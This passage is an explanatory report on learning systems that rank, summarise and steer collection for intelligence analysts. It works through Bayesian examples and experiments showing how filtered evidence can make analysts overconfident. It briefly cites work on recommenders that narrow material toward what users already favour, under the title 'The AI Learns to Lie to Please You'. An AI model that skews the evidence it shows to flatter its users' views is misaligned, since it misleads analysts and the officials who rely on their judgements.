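# Learning systems that choose what intelligence analysts see, and the risk of only confirming results

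## Intelligence analysis and the learning systems used in it

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed forces and other groups into judgements that decision-makers can use. Many work for government intelligence agencies, of which the United States alone has 18, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Some of the material analysts use is secret, such as satellite pictures, intercepted messages and reports from human informants. The rest is "open source", which means anyone can read or buy it.

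There is now a good deal of software between this material and the analyst. Much of it learns, meaning that its behaviour depends on patterns in past data and sometimes on what a particular analyst has searched for or opened. Such software can spare an analyst thousands of useless pages, but it could also leave the analyst with evidence for only one view, perhaps without anyone noticing. How serious that danger is depends partly on which task the software does.

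### From a question to a report

Intelligence analysis usually starts with a question from someone who has to act. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles up close, so they have an intelligence service gather and interpret the information for them.

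In an invented case, State A has moved several brigades towards its border with State B. State A's defence ministry calls the movement an exercise, and State A has held exercises in the same region before. A minister in a third country wants to know whether this is another exercise or preparation for an attack. The question goes to one analyst, who thinks an exercise is more likely because of the earlier ones.

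The service first turns the minister's question into tasking, which means telling a sensor, a source or a collection team what to look for. It asks a satellite operator for pictures of the railway yards near the border, an intercept unit to listen for the brigades' radio traffic, and a case officer to find out from an informant in State A's capital what orders the units have received. Gathering this material is called collection. The material is seldom ready to read, so the next stage is processing, in which people or programs transcribe and translate the calls, count the vehicles in the pictures and index everything so that someone can find it later.

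Analysis in the narrow sense begins only then. The analyst compares the material with both explanations, judges how far to trust each source, and looks for what is missing. The report gives the minister a judgement, the reasons for it and some indication of confidence, usually after colleagues and editors have challenged the draft. In practice, the steps overlap a good deal. An analyst who notices a gap may ask for new pictures before writing anything, and the minister's reaction may start the process again.

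Opponents also hide evidence from analysts and plant false evidence. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, quotes Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, who compares an analyst's job to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent keeps stealing pieces and adding pieces from a different puzzle. State A may be staging some of what the satellites record.

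### Why nobody reads everything

Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told Bajak (2024), in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, that an open-source analyst at the agency cannot possibly digest the media and other information that comes in each day. One contractor, Rhombus Power, draws on more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages, all of them open source, so that count excludes intercepts and secret satellite pictures. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's head of AI, told an audience that "content triage" is a huge part of the agency's work. Triage here means sorting incoming material by whether it deserves a person's time.

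Even with more time, analysts could not read everything, because agencies keep information in compartments and analysts can read only those they have access to. Mulchandani added that agencies often separate data for legal reasons unrelated to security. Most collectors and analysts also work on a few countries and topics, though the agencies have to warn of trouble nearly anywhere.

Somebody or something has to choose what an analyst sees, and this was true long before computers. An analyst's own search terms are a filter, and so is a colleague who forwards some cables and not others. With software, more of the choosing happens out of the analyst's sight.

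### How software reaches the analyst

Software can push items to analysts who have not asked for them. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, told Bajak that before 2024 the agency was already using programs that alerted analysts outside working hours to possibly important developments. The alert could indicate only that there was something the analyst should come in and look at, because a description of the event would be classified. A recommender is a more elaborate system of this kind. It picks items for a particular user without a specific question, ranking them by their estimated value to that user. An alert, report or daily summary that it selects for one analyst is a tailored notice. In the State A case, the analyst might find at the top of the screen in the morning twelve of the several thousand items that came in overnight.

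A program can also answer questions. The analyst types "Has State A called up reservists this month?" and a language model assistant searches the files and writes a reply. Unlike with a pushed notice, the analyst has chosen the topic, but the program still chooses the documents it bases the answer on.

Software can also steer collection. In automated tasking, a program makes some of the choices about where to point a sensor or which channel to monitor. It might send the next satellite pass over the border railway yards instead of the military hospitals further back. A determined analyst can still find a picture of the hospitals that a recommender ranked too low, but only if the satellite took one.

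One product may do several of these jobs, and an analyst may not know which one it is doing. The distinction still matters because it affects where to look for missing evidence, which may have been ranked low, missed by the search behind an answer, or never collected.

### What the National Academies envisaged in 2019

Interest in automating analysis is older than today's language models. In 2013 In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence agencies' venture capital firm, agreed with the company Narrative Science to develop a version of Quill, a program that turned data into prose, for intelligence work. IARPA, the agencies' advanced research arm, sponsored Open Source Indicators, a project that scanned public data for signs of coming unrest or disease. In early 2014 the project reported detecting outbreaks in Latin America up to two weeks before local media or officials did. Programs of that generation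 suited subjects with plenty of measurements, such as missile tests. One of them might have written a decent paragraph on how many vehicles State A had moved, but it would have been much harder to write about whether State A's leaders meant to use them, because evidence of intent is fragmentary and mostly not numerical.

The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) described a "human–machine ecosystem" in which analysts and AI agents would work as collaborators. The survey used "agent" broadly, for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including people. Today the word more often means a language model that carries out multi-step work such as searching and drafting. The survey also distinguished automation, where a machine does a set task predictably, from autonomy, where a machine can choose a course of action to fit new circumstances.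 It preferred to call the ecosystem's AI agents "semiautonomous", to stress that people would stay involved in critical decisions.

In such an arrangement, usually called human-machine teaming, people and software each do part of a task and respond to each other. The survey compared an analyst's work with and without it.

| The analyst's activity | Traditional work | Work in the ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
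| Keeping track of important questions | The analyst keeps and revises a personal list | The analyst enters and rates questions in a shared database; the system compares them with other analysts' questions and may suggest more |
| Keeping up with new information | The analyst sets up searches, filters the results and reads the selection | The system learns from the searches of this analyst and others, and a recommender presents material unasked; the analyst rates it |
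| Analysing what has come in | The analyst judges accuracy and importance, and may have time for only a few of the possible questions | Analyst and system form hypotheses together; the system searches for supporting and conflicting evidence on the top-rated ones |
| Reporting | The analyst writes, gives sources and defends the text with colleagues | The analyst picks a working hypothesis and the system drafts the report for review |
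| Building expertise | The analyst explores new models and tools when time permits | The system keeps up with models and theories, and flags information that fits none of them |

In the State A case, the system might detect that a nearby energy analyst has been searching for fuel purchases by State A's railways, and alert both people so they can talk. The table includes this function, which seems plainly useful.

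Two other entries in the table are harder to reconcile. The recommender learns from the analyst's ratings of what is relevant and valuable, but the system also looks for evidence that conflicts with the leading hypotheses. An analyst who thinks State A is holding an exercise may well rate reports about the exercise as the relevant ones, and the table doesn't show how the search for conflicting evidence would stay effective after months of such ratings. The table also has no row for tasking, although the committee expected the system to include automated data collection.

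The committee was describing the research that agencies would need, not proposing to build anything, and it conceded that suitable autonomous systems might not yet exist. But parts of its vision were closer than that suggests. In the same year, Rhombus Power used generative AI to write summaries of evidence for US agencies in Sable Spear, an operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Bajak reported that the operation found twice as many companies in the trade as human analysts alone had found. Rhombus later forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. This was roughly the State A question, and Rhombus answered it correctly. However, a service that watches many borders also needs to know the rate of false alarms, which one correct forecast does not give.

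### The CIA's use of AI in 2025 and 2026

OSIRIS is the CIA tool with the fullest public description. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US agencies were using it on open-source material. It writes annotated summaries, and analysts can ask follow-up questions through a chatbot. According to a paper from the Aspen Institute (2024), its language model summarises material that earlier AI steps produced. An analyst reading an OSIRIS summary is therefore at least two stages of software away from the original broadcast or newspaper, and an item lost at the first stage cannot appear in the summary.

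The present state of OSIRIS is unconfirmed. In April 2025 Raman spoke of an open-source tool available to the whole US intelligence community, but The Washington Times (2025) did not name it. In November 2026 Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed a breach of an open-source analysis system affecting the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. That system has not been publicly named either, and the CIA declined to comment. A recommender can learn from records of what analysts search for, and Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress pointed out that an intruder who can see those searches learns the analysts' priorities and blind spots.

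In May 2024 Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI on classified networks for anything major. In a talk in April 2025, Raman said that the agency was using it on top-secret systems to summarize, search and generate ideas, including counter-assumptions to an analyst's own argument. Vanderbilt University (2025), which hosted the talk, reported that Raman's office had also built a central platform for deploying AI models and a searchable store of tools and datasets.

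A year later the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, went further, saying that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, check drafts against the agency's standards, sort material and flag trends, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He predicted that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The same article reports that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that coworkers would be in all the agency's analytic platforms in two years, and describes the report as written with no human involvement. Defense One's description leaves open the possibility that a person checked the text.

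Of the uses in the 2019 table, drafting is clearly now in practice, and help with hypotheses has at least begun. The public statements give less clear evidence of a recommender that learns from each analyst's ratings. "Flagging trends" might refer to such a system or to something much simpler.

In a speech on 30 June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency's policy is to take "smart risks", experiment and correct course along the way, because no approach to new technology is risk-free (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment; the agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months. Ratcliffe did not mention any test of whether the tools make analysts' judgements more accurate.

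Ratcliffe also said that "only people can decide which path to follow", and Ellis made a similar promise about analysts' thinking. These assurances concern the final decision. The State A analyst could make every judgement personally and still be judging items that a program had picked.

Writers in the CIA's publications disagree about which danger is greater. Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the US intelligence community may become obsolete unless it changes radically. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

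### NATO's Maven system

NATO's main publicly known system is Maven Smart System NATO, from the American company Palantir. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence fusion among the system's purposes, along with targeting, planning and faster decisions. Fusion means combining reports from different sensors and sources into one picture. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that US military commands around the world already used Maven heavily.

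By August 2025 Maven was in place across Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, and the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) was training staff so that it could use the system in the large exercises it directs. This use does not mean anyone yet knows how Maven affects the quality of judgement. According to the defence publisher Janes, Vice Admiral Morley said of its installation at two NATO headquarters that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". NATO now has a Task Force Maven, directed by Colonel Arnel David, whom Forces News profiled in *Melting the frozen middle*.

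Maven is a command system, and intelligence is only one of its inputs. If State A's brigades moved towards a NATO border, a commander and an intelligence analyst might look at the same fused picture. Sharing it could speed up their conversation, but it would also leave them with the same gaps in their information.

### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

Nearly all of this information comes from speeches, press releases and interviews, in which officials choose what to disclose. In 2024 Mulchandani told Bajak that OSIRIS was the only large language model project the CIA had made public. Even work on public material can be secret. The researcher Jeffrey Richelson requested the charter of Open Source Works, a CIA unit that used no clandestine sources. The agency replied that whether such records existed was classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charter of Open Source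 Org is Classified, CIA Says*.

The officials' statements show that agencies have these tools and roughly what the tools are for. They do not include what outsiders would need to judge the effect on analysts, such as which signals a ranking system learns from, what it ranks too low for anyone to see, how often analysts overrule it, and how often it is wrong. The CIA officials say even less about steering. They mention sorting, searching, summarising and drafting, but not whether a program already chooses any of the agency's collection targets. Outsiders therefore have to infer how such systems affect judgement from experiments, comparable civilian systems and the past cases that governments have opened to inspection.

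## What it means to receive only confirming results

If every report on the analyst's screen points to an attack, State A may really be about to attack, or the filter may be at fault. To tell which, the analyst needs some idea of how much a single report should change a judgement, and of what happens when other reports never arrive.

### How much one report should count

Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. A picture of tanks on railway wagons is of very little use to the State A analyst, because State A would send tanks by rail for an exercise too. A report that the army has sent stocks of blood to the border is more diagnostic, because an army needs blood when it expects casualties but mostly doesn't for an exercise.

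The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of receiving the report if State A is preparing an attack, divided by the probability of receiving it if State A is holding an exercise. Suppose State A would send blood forward before 60% of attacks and 30% of exercises. The ratio is then 2. A ratio of 1 means that the report is useless for this question, and a ratio of 1/2 means that it favours an exercise as strongly as the blood report favours an attack. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the analyst's judgement:

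odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

An analyst who starts at even odds and receives the blood report should move to odds of 2 to 1 in favor of an attack, a probability of 67%. If there are several reports and they are independent under each hypothesis, the analyst multiplies their likelihood ratios. Two cables that repeat the same informant are not independent and should count roughly as one.

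### Ten reports, six of them on the screen

Suppose there are ten independent reports. Five favour an attack, each with a ratio of 2, and five favour an exercise, each with a ratio of 1/2. The analyst has set aside the earlier leaning towards an exercise and starts at even odds. An analyst who reads all ten should also finish at even odds, because the five doublings and the five halvings cancel out.

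A filter might pass all five attack reports but only one of the exercise reports, perhaps because the analyst opened several alarming items last week and a recommender that learns from clicks now ranks such items higher. None of the six displayed reports is false, but an analyst who takes them at face value will double the odds of an attack five times, halve them once, and arrive, with no arithmetic error, at 16 to 1, or 94%.

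An analyst who knows how the filter works can correct for it. Suppose every report favours either an attack or an exercise, and the filter passes all the attack reports and a fifth of the exercise reports. Ratios of 2 and 1/2 then imply that two thirds of all reports favour an attack when one is coming, and one third do when it is only an exercise. Of 15 reports written before an attack, ten would favour an attack and five an exercise. The filter would pass all ten attack reports and one exercise report, so 10 of the 11 displayed reports would favour an attack. Of 15 reports written during an exercise, the filter would pass all five attack reports and two of the ten exercise reports, so 5 of the 7 displayed would favour an attack.

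An attack report on the screen is therefore not much more likely in one case than in the other. Its corrected ratio is 10/11 divided by 5/7, which is about 1.27 instead of 2. The one exercise report is stronger evidence than it looked, because the filter stops most reports like it. Its corrected ratio is 1/11 divided by 2/7, which is about 0.32 instead of 0.5. Five attack reports at 1.27 and one exercise report at 0.32 give odds of about 1.06 to 1, or a probability of 52%.

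| What the analyst uses | Calculation | Odds on an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reports | 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Six displayed reports, ignoring the filter | 2⁵ × 1/2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Six displayed reports, each corrected for the filter | (14/11)⁵ × 7/22 | about 1.06 to 1 | 52% |
| Six displayed reports, the filter's rule and the total of ten | 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ | 1 to 1 | 50% |

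The last row works because this filter never stops an attack report, so the four missing reports must all favour an exercise. But both corrections depend on the share of each kind of report that gets through and the number held back, and a ranking system seldom displays either.

The filter could just as easily favor evidence of an exercise. The analyst would then be 94% sure that the brigades were on an exercise, which is the worse mistake if they are about to cross the border.

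### Other reasons for one-sided evidence

A confirming-only stream is information that reaches an analyst with most of the evidence against their current view missing, whatever the cause. The term describes the information, not the analyst.

Confirmation bias is a fault in the reader. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief. An analyst can have this bias even when the file is balanced. Without it, an analyst can still reach 94% from the six displayed reports.

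Political pressure is different because someone with authority wants a particular answer. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), a review of the biases that recommenders could bring to intelligence work, quotes Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, on this pressure in connection with Iraq's weapons. Pillar compares the agencies' task to searching under rocks in a field with too many to turn over. If policymakers keep asking about certain rocks, the agencies concentrate on those, and the volume of reporting makes whatever is under them look like a bigger part of the problem than it is. Such pressure can produce a stream of only confirming results even if every analyst is fair-minded and no software is involved.

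Finally, the evidence may really be one-sided. If only six reports had ever existed, five favouring an attack and one an exercise, 16 to 1 would have been the right odds, and the analyst's screen would look the same as it does with the filter. So a long run of agreeing reports doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. To find out, someone has to look at a sample of what the filter held back, because studying the agreeing reports more carefully won't reveal whether the filter caused the agreement.

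### How analysts treat contrary evidence that does arrive

Most experiments on confirmation bias use small puzzles with fewer than ten pieces of information. A few have come closer to an analyst's work. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked them which of three routes an enemy attack would probably take. The analysts, working in pairs, then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

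The evidence was evenly balanced, so it gave the analysts no reason to become surer of either route, yet their confidence tended to rise. They usually recognised when a report contradicted them, but they gave it less weight than a supporting report. They often rated it as neutral and sometimes attributed it to enemy deception. Enemies do plant reports, but they might just as well plant ones that agree with the analyst.

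In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the US government, tried to find out whether people misread contrary evidence or read it correctly and then discount it. They recruited 24 volunteers, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. The volunteers' task was to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. Nobody has conclusively established the cause. The candidates were a mechanical rammer that pushed the powder bags too hard, a spark from static electricity, and sabotage by a gun captain.

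Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. After each batch, they divided 100 points among the three explanations according to how likely they thought each was. They also rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported or contradicted each explanation, from −2 to +2. The experimenters arranged the batches so that the rammer and sabotage looked best at first, but in their judgement static electricity was the strongest explanation by the end.

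In 984 ratings of evidence that the experimenters considered diagnostic, participants reversed its direction only 14 times. The bias appeared instead in how much weight they gave the evidence. The more confident people were in an explanation, the more strongly they thought the next batch of evidence supported it, with a correlation of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.23 among participants with intelligence experience and 0.47 among the others. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) is the journal version of this experiment, so the two publications should count as one result.

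The MITRE result agrees with the Army one, but it comes from two dozen volunteers at one company. Some discounting of contrary reports may also be reasonable, because a surprising report is more likely to be an error. An analyst with good grounds for expecting an exercise should be a little more suspicious of an informant who reports the opposite. The correlation does not distinguish this caution from bias.

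Analysts also don't always show the bias. In a later experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets chose between pairs of hypotheses; 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, and 19% relied only on evidence consistent with a hypothesis.

How much a filter matters depends on how the analyst weighs reports. An analyst who leans towards expecting an attack and treats every exercise report as neutral, as the Army analysts often did, reaches odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, from either the six displayed reports or all ten. Repairing the filter would not change this analyst's estimate, but if an analyst weighs reports fairly, it would lower the estimate from 94% to 50%. Most people are presumably somewhere in between.

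### Do confirming-only streams cause overconfidence?

The argument that these systems make analysts overconfident has two premises. The first is that the system selects reports based on the analyst's current view, so reports that agree with it appear too often. The second is that the analyst treats the reports on the screen as a fair sample and doesn't correct for how they were selected. If both are true, the analyst ends up more confident than the full set of reports would justify.

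The claim about selection has the weaker support. According to *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, a number of simulations show recommenders and their users drifting together towards a narrower range of material. But the modellers assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen and choose accordingly, and that the recommender responds to those choices. These assumptions make some narrowing likely, though the argument gains a little support from the fact that simulations of quite different design all produce it. Causal evidence from real platforms is scarce. In experiments that paid people to stay off social media for several weeks, polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others. None of this evidence comes from an intelligence agency.

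People also choose evidence for themselves, and studies conflict on whether they favour evidence that confirms their view. The Army analysts looked for confirming evidence. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them pick from a list of 24 questions. The students chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could point to guilt. All of them had just received either training in a method against confirmation bias or general information about biases, so they may have been more careful than usual to avoid bias.

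The claim that people fail to correct for filtering has been easier to test, because an experimenter can build the filter and knows exactly what it removes. The participants in these experiments are mostly students, but that may matter less than it seems. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, which includes a meta-analysis, finds no compelling reason to think that confirmation bias works differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere.

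*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes an experiment with an information source that favored evidence for each participant's first guess. A computer drew six numbers, each between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The source then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to reach three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it. A control group saw the same numbers plus a rough version of the missing ones.

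In one task the six numbers averaged 110, and the source held back a 50 and a 90. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would have answered 130. The mean answer was 110 in the control group and 119 in the filtered group. Over all eight tasks, the filtered group's answers fell roughly halfway between the correct inference and the result of ignoring the missing numbers completely.

That average combines many people who corrected fully with many who did not correct at all, and fewer than one might expect fell in between. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help. A short reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut participants' neglect by about half, which suggests that many had simply not thought of them.

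*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports an experiment whose filter is closer to the one in the ten-report example. Students at the University of Valencia had to guess whether 10, 40 or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red one but only a tenth of the blue ones. The three percentages were equally likely, so students should have guessed 60% about a third of the time. The students were in three groups of 62, which differed in what they knew about the filter.

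| What the students knew | How often they guessed 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

Students who knew the filter's rule did not make the error, but knowing only that a filter existed barely reduced it. All three groups grew more confident over the rounds, and the misled students were as confident as those who knew the rule. Many of the misled students saw samples that were almost entirely red, although they knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

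Many of Enke's participants failed to use the rule, which is a little odd because they also knew it exactly. The most likely explanation is that the number task was harder than the simple urn problem. Neglect in the number task rose when Enke made the arithmetic harder, even though the missing numbers were just as easy to infer. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes.

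Intelligence analysts are probably in the same position as the students who knew that some draws were hidden. They know that software ranks their material, but few will know what share of each kind of report it drops, and real questions are far more complex than one about red and blue balls. Analysts have professional training that the students lacked, but López-Pérez and colleagues found that students who had studied statistics did no better than the others.

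The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone, because it also requires the analyst's beliefs to shift with the displayed reports. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Participants stated a belief, received a recommendation from an AI system and could then revise the belief. In 78.6% of cases they left it unchanged, mostly where it already fitted the recommendation, so agreement often had no effect on what they believed. But a single recommendation differs from a week of reports, and confidence did rise among the Army analysts and the students with the urns.

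The conclusion also depends on how confident the analyst is to begin with. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes a dispute over whether national security officials tend to be too confident, or too cautious because their professions discourage taking analytic risks. If an analyst is habitually cautious, seeing only confirming results might raise their confidence in a judgement from 60% to the 80% that the full evidence supports. That would be luck, because confirming results would raise their confidence just as much if the judgement were wrong.

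### When looking for expected evidence makes sense

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected to the kind of advice one might give analysts here, which is to stop looking for evidence that fits their view. They disputed the usual reading of a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960, which Cheikes and colleagues describe. The experimenter gives the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind them. Most people think of "numbers that go up by two" and test it with examples such as 1-3-5. They keep hearing that their examples fit, and never discover that the rule is any three ascending numbers.

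The strategy fails here because the true rule is broader than the guess. If the rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", the test 1-3-5 would have failed and exposed the error. Klayman and Ha pointed out that in some situations, people can only find out they are wrong by testing examples they expect to fit. In *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, Collins quotes Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, who says that scientists routinely test this way, deriving a prediction from a favourite theory and checking whether it holds. Klein adds that a number of studies in natural settings have not found confirmation bias.

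The same holds for State A. Suppose the analyst suspects an attack and asks for pictures of field hospitals behind the brigades. State A would set them up before 90% of attacks and for 30% of exercises. Finding them multiplies the odds of an attack by 3. Not finding them divides the odds by 7, because they would be missing before only 10% of attacks but during 70% of exercises. A search meant to confirm the attack hypothesis could therefore lower its odds by a larger factor than it could raise them.

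Looking for expected evidence tests a hypothesis only if the analyst hears when the search fails. A picture of a hospital is a more obvious item for a morning summary than a picture of an empty field where a hospital was expected. If the system reports successful searches and drops unsuccessful ones, the analyst sees only confirming results, even though the method of testing was sensible. The objection therefore defends the analyst's habit of looking for expected evidence, but it makes the filter more important.

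### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long had an official answer to confirmation bias. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and both a US government primer of 2009 and a British Ministry of Defence handbook of 2013 recommend it. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, makes a table with one column for each, and enters the evidence row by row. For State A it might begin like this:

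| Evidence | Attack | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks arrive by rail | Consistent | Consistent |
| Blood stocks move to the border | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The army calls up reservists for six months | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The brigades' orders give a date for returning to barracks | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The analyst works across the rows, asking how each item bears on every hypothesis. The tanks fit both hypotheses, so the analyst removes them as undiagnostic. The analyst then counts only the inconsistent entries, weighted by strength and credibility, and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest. Here that is an attack, which has one inconsistent entry while the other hypothesis has two. Finally, the analyst checks whether the answer would survive if a key item were wrong, and lists future signs that would confirm or refute it.

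ACH makes it hard to ignore a rival hypothesis altogether. But it departs from Bayes' rule, because it discards the strength of the supporting evidence and has no place for starting odds. If State A has moved brigades to this border nine times before, each time for an exercise, that history matters a lot, but it doesn't fit naturally into any row of the matrix.

The method also does not compensate for a filter. If the analyst enters the six displayed reports from the earlier example, five are inconsistent with the exercise hypothesis and one is inconsistent with the attack hypothesis. The analyst would choose the attack hypothesis, which is also the result of the uncorrected calculation. Heuer's advice to look for disproof could prompt a search for the four missing reports, but only if the analyst can search beyond what the system offers.

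Half of the participants in the USS *Iowa* experiment used ACH. Among those with no intelligence experience, the correlation between confidence and later evidence ratings was much lower with ACH (0.19) than without it (0.77). Among the experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Each of these four groups had only five or seven people.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to a half-day course in ACH before the task and let the other half work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each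 was in every tribe. Bayes' rule makes a tribe called the Conda the most likely answer, with a probability of 46%.

Nine of the 25 analysts with ACH training chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing at random would have produced about six in each group. The trained analysts paid more attention to which facts were diagnostic, but only three of them used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. The trained analysts were also less consistent, as nine of them reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table, while all 16 untrained analysts whose work could be checked reached conclusions that matched their reasoning.

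Most of the trained analysts did not fully apply what they had learned. Only five relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Most of the untrained analysts also added up both sides, so there was less bias to correct than the method's supporters assume. The experiment is a fair test of ACH as agencies teach and use it, but weaker evidence of what would happen if people followed it exactly. The tribe problem is also far tidier than a real one. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. That seems right for weighing evidence, but ACH may help more when analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves.

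Later tests have not shown that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability. The probability judgments of those who used ACH were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique. Law students who learned ACH chose much the same questions as those who had only read about bias.

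Two other approaches have done better, though on less evidence. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) adjusted the probabilities each British analyst had given so that they added up to 100%, then combined them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. The method cannot help if all the analysts have read the same filtered reports, because combining their answers does not supply information that none of them saw.

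*Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*, by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, tested a method in which analysts trace the chain of reasoning from a hypothesis to a sensor reading and list other possible causes at every link. An analyst who thinks a chemical plant is leaking might list an earlier spill, a harmless chemical with a similar signature, and a faulty sensor. Ten specialists worked through six problems, and five of the specialists used the method. The other five tended to see support for false hypotheses, and the method reduced this tendency. For State A, the analyst might ask what besides an attack could have sent blood to the border, and whether the informant saw blood at all.

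## Tailored notices: how a system chooses what to push, and how the choice can narrow

If the State A analyst ends up with a filter that passes every report pointing to an attack and stops four out of five pointing to an exercise, the cause will probably be ordinary engineering decisions about how to rank documents and whose behaviour to learn from, rather than intent. The best public evidence about those decisions comes from research that agencies have funded.

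### The tailored daily report

People select and write the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary of new intelligence for the US president. In 2022 the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a collaboration between the National Security Agency and North Carolina State University (NC State), challenged researchers to produce something similar automatically for each analyst. The lab called it a tailored daily report, or TLDR, after the internet abbreviation for "too long, didn't read". Work began at an eight-week summer conference, scheduled for 13 June to 5 August according to NC State's *Too Long, Didn't Read?* (2022). About 40 academics, students, industry staff and government researchers took part, according to *Selected Papers from the 2022 Summer Conference on Applied Data Science (SCADS)* in the journal Analytics.

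At the 2023 conference, Girona, Peters and colleagues asked 14 people with experience as analysts or in related roles what they would want from such a report (*The Analyst's Hierarchy of Needs*, 2024). Most thought the analyst, not the system, should decide what is relevant. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a product whose purpose is to pick a few items from thousands.

They also meant different things by "relevant". Analysts who work on near-real-time material wanted whatever had just come in, while a mission manager, who oversees a team's output, wanted less discovery and more summary of what the team had already produced. Others wanted to pick up where they had left off. Some questioned whether the report should be tailored to an individual, and suggested tailoring it to the team or its objectives. On the State A desk, this choice would determine whether an analyst who expects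 an exercise and a colleague who expects an attack get the same morning report.

The public papers from the challenge describe prototypes, interviews and small interface tests, and no agency appears to have said publicly that it uses a daily report of this kind. By 2026 the summer conference had moved on to AI agents. NC State's *AI Research for National Security* describes 27 collaborators and 11 projects, including Missing Accomplice, a tool that uses half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron to work out who reported to whom. The tool stores an analyst's working hypotheses in a separate layer that colleagues can review. A recommender may also come to reflect an analyst's hypothesis by learning from clicks, but it gives colleagues nothing to review.

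### From an incoming report to a score

*Recommender Systems for the Department of Defense and Intelligence Community* (2016) gives the clearest public account of the ranking itself, with small worked examples. Gadepally, Hancock and colleagues wrote it at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Language models have since improved several steps in the method, but the logic is much the same.

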